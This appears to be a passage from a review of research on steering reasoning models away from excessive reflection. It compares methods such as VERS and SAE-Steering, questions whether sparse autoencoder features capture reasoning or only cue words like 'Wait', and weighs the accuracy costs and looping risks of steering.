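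Steering along random directions made the traces longer, so the reduction in tokens doesn't come from merely disturbing the model. The prompt is a strong alternative to steering. On GSM8K it reduced token use by 34.9 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy, and it doesn't require access to hidden states.

Vitenko gives average lengths for these tests but no loop rates. In a smaller test of 150 questions, VERS shortened the median trace by 55 per cent, so its effect is not limited to a few endless traces. In the same test, VERS and the difference-between-averages method both removed about 90 per cent of the paragraphs that open with words of doubt, such as "Wait". The difference-between-averages method shortened the median trace by only 27 per cent, so removing those paragraphs evidently accounts for only part of the reduction under VERS.

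A model can also learn the shorter style. After training on its own steered solutions, Qwen3-8B used 33.2 per cent fewer tokens on new mathematics problems without steering. Training on its shortest unsteered solutions reduced token use by only 0.2 per cent.

### Selecting a strategy with SAE-Steering

*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SAE-Steering, a tool meant to control how a model reasons, for instance by making it backtrack or verify a result by another method. The tool searches the 65,536 features in a sparse autoencoder for a suitable one.

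The tool first calculates how much each feature would raise the score of every word in the vocabulary. A feature is a candidate for verification if the words it raises most include several from a list such as "another", "example", "case" and "approach". This filter removes over 99 per cent of the features. The tool then steers with each remaining feature on a small set of problems and keeps the one that most often produces the intended strategy.

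Language models acting as judges compared steered and unsteered continuations of up to 512 tokens. Across five strategies and two models, SAE-Steering made the intended strategy more prominent in 76 per cent of cases on AIME problems and 87 per cent on GPQA. Steering with difference-of-means vectors did so in 62 per cent on AIME and 72 per cent on GPQA.

In a small test, Fang and colleagues subtracted the verification feature from the distilled Llama model's hidden states throughout its answers to AIME 2024. Verification passages fell from 13 to 9 per response, and the average trace shrank from about 14,000 to 12,000 tokens. They did not count loops in this test, and with traces this long, a small decrease in the number of loops could shorten the average by the same amount.

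### Whether the features respond to reasoning or to words

Reasoning traces are full of words such as "Wait", "But" and "Let", so a feature that separates traces from other text may simply detect those words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

They give a mathematical reason to expect it. A sparse autoencoder is penalised for every active feature. In their simplified model, this penalty lowers each feature's activation by a fixed amount and sets small activations to zero. Suppose the word "wait" contributes an activation of 3 along one direction, while the reasoning behind it contributes 0.3 along each of 100 other directions. Both contributions have the same length, because √(100 × 0.3²) is 3. If the penalty lowers every activation by 0.5, the word's activation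 falls to 2.5 and all 100 of the reasoning's activations become zero.

Ma and colleagues picked the 100 features in each combination that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature, usually three, into the web text. Depending on the combination, between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became significantly more active, including some whose activity rose only slightly.

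For each of 248 features that had not responded to the inserted words, Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed what the feature might detect. It then wrote ordinary text that should activate the feature and paraphrased reasoning that should not. Many features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". None of the 248 met the definition of a genuine reasoning feature, which must not respond to such phrases and must stay active when the same reasoning is reworded.

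That definition is strict, and Ma and colleagues tested the features on passages of only 64 tokens, too short to show whether a feature follows an argument over many paragraphs. They also say that their results concern single features and do not rule out reasoning spread across many. The argument about the penalty doesn't apply to directions computed as a difference between averages, because these don't use a sparse autoencoder. But those directions can still pick up surface words from their labels. SEAL sorted its paragraphs by keyword, and Reflection Steering used text patterns for two of its three models.

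Fang and colleagues provide the best available reply to Ma and colleagues, though they do not address them directly. They compared SAE-Steering with raising the scores of the same keywords. Raising the scores succeeded in only 41 per cent of cases on AIME and 49 per cent on GPQA. In one example, a model was testing values of *m* one by one. Boosting "another" made it write "another value" and keep testing, whereas steering with the feature made it consider a different approach. A feature chosen for the words it promotes can therefore have effects beyond promoting them.

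However, the judges also saw only the text, so a phrase such as "Let me think about another approach" may have convinced them that the approach had changed even when the mathematics stayed the same. They agreed with human annotators 82 per cent of the time, but the same phrases can mislead people too.

Vitenko found other evidence that a model can check its work without the usual words for doing so. In one example, forbidding words of doubt led the model to check its work in Chinese. Across 400 problems, banning these words everywhere cut token use by 30.5 per cent and lowered accuracy by 5.06 points, whereas half-strength VERS cut token use by almost as much and lowered accuracy by only 1.62 points.

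If weakening a feature for "Wait" made loops rarer, the method would be useful even if the feature only detected the word. In that case, though, the result would show that the word leads into loops without showing that reflection does.

### Where less reflection costs accuracy

Steering away from reflection lowers accuracy little on problems a model would have solved anyway, and more on hard ones. With VERS, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy did not change on the easiest fifth of MATH-500's difficulty scale, but it fell by 8.2 points on the hardest fifth. The table shows results on 128 contest problems for four Qwen3 models, with the steering strength tuned separately for each.

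| Model | Correct without steering, per cent | Change in accuracy, points | Tokens saved, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.0 | −7.0 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.7 | −3.2 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.6 | −5.4 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 83.4 | −5.6 | 22.5 |

Larger models sometimes lost accuracy too. Reflection Steering also lowered GPQA-Diamond accuracy by about 1.5 to 2 points in all three models tested. When Fang and colleagues reduced verification, AIME accuracy fell from 46.7 to 43.3 per cent, a difference of one problem out of 30.

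Useful checks are rare but hard to tell from useless ones. Vitenko asked the 1.7-billion-parameter model for an answer before and after each episode of doubt in 1,000 traces. Only 1.8 per cent of the episodes turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 41 per cent left a right answer unchanged. In most of the remaining episodes, the answer was wrong both times.

A direction built from only the useless checks was almost identical to one built from the useful checks, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99. Subtracting either one suppresses both kinds of checking. A probe could predict fairly well whether a useful check was about to begin, with an AUROC of 0.84. But when Vitenko switched the steering off at those moments, the model saved fewer tokens than when the software skipped the same share of breaks at random, and it was no more accurate.

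Stopping early can also lower accuracy. In another test, Vitenko waited until the model had given the same trial answer four times in a row. Returning that answer immediately lowered accuracy by 13.7 points compared with letting the model continue. Continuing with VERS cut the remaining reasoning by 75 per cent and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, with an uncertainty of about 3 points either way. A model that appears to be overthinking can therefore still be correcting a mistake.

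### Steering that makes traces endless

Too much steering can cause loops instead of preventing them. Fang and colleagues start each feature at a high strength and lower it step by step until the output stops repeating. When Vitenko steered Qwen3-235B-A22B a third more strongly than its tuned setting, the model reached the token limit in 39 per cent of responses, which Vitenko attributes to loops. These failures resemble the loops that Hiraoka and Inui caused by boosting random neurons, and they provide little evidence about reflection.

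Vitenko also reversed the steering by subtracting *N*. At a quarter of full strength, this raised the average number of paragraphs with words of doubt from 28.7 to 53.2 per response and hardly changed accuracy. At full strength, the outputs became more than three times as long, and 55 per cent of them reached the token limit, compared with 0.75 per cent without steering. Random directions of the same strength had lengthened outputs by at most 19 per cent in the tests on easier questions. The disturbance caused by any steering is therefore unlikely to explain the result on its own, and strong enough steering towards doubt can apparently keep a model from finishing.

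But a trace can reach the limit without looping. Vitenko did not report how many of these traces repeated a sentence, returned to one doubt in new words, or kept raising new doubts. The experiment also does not show that natural loops begin this way.

A direct test would use a model that often loops without steering, such as the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with greedy decoding. Researchers could weaken its reflection direction from the start of each trace and count verbatim and semantic loops separately. If reflection starts these loops, both kinds should become rarer. If the model loops because it can't find the next step, as Pipis and colleagues propose, it may still loop but repeat text that doesn't express doubt.
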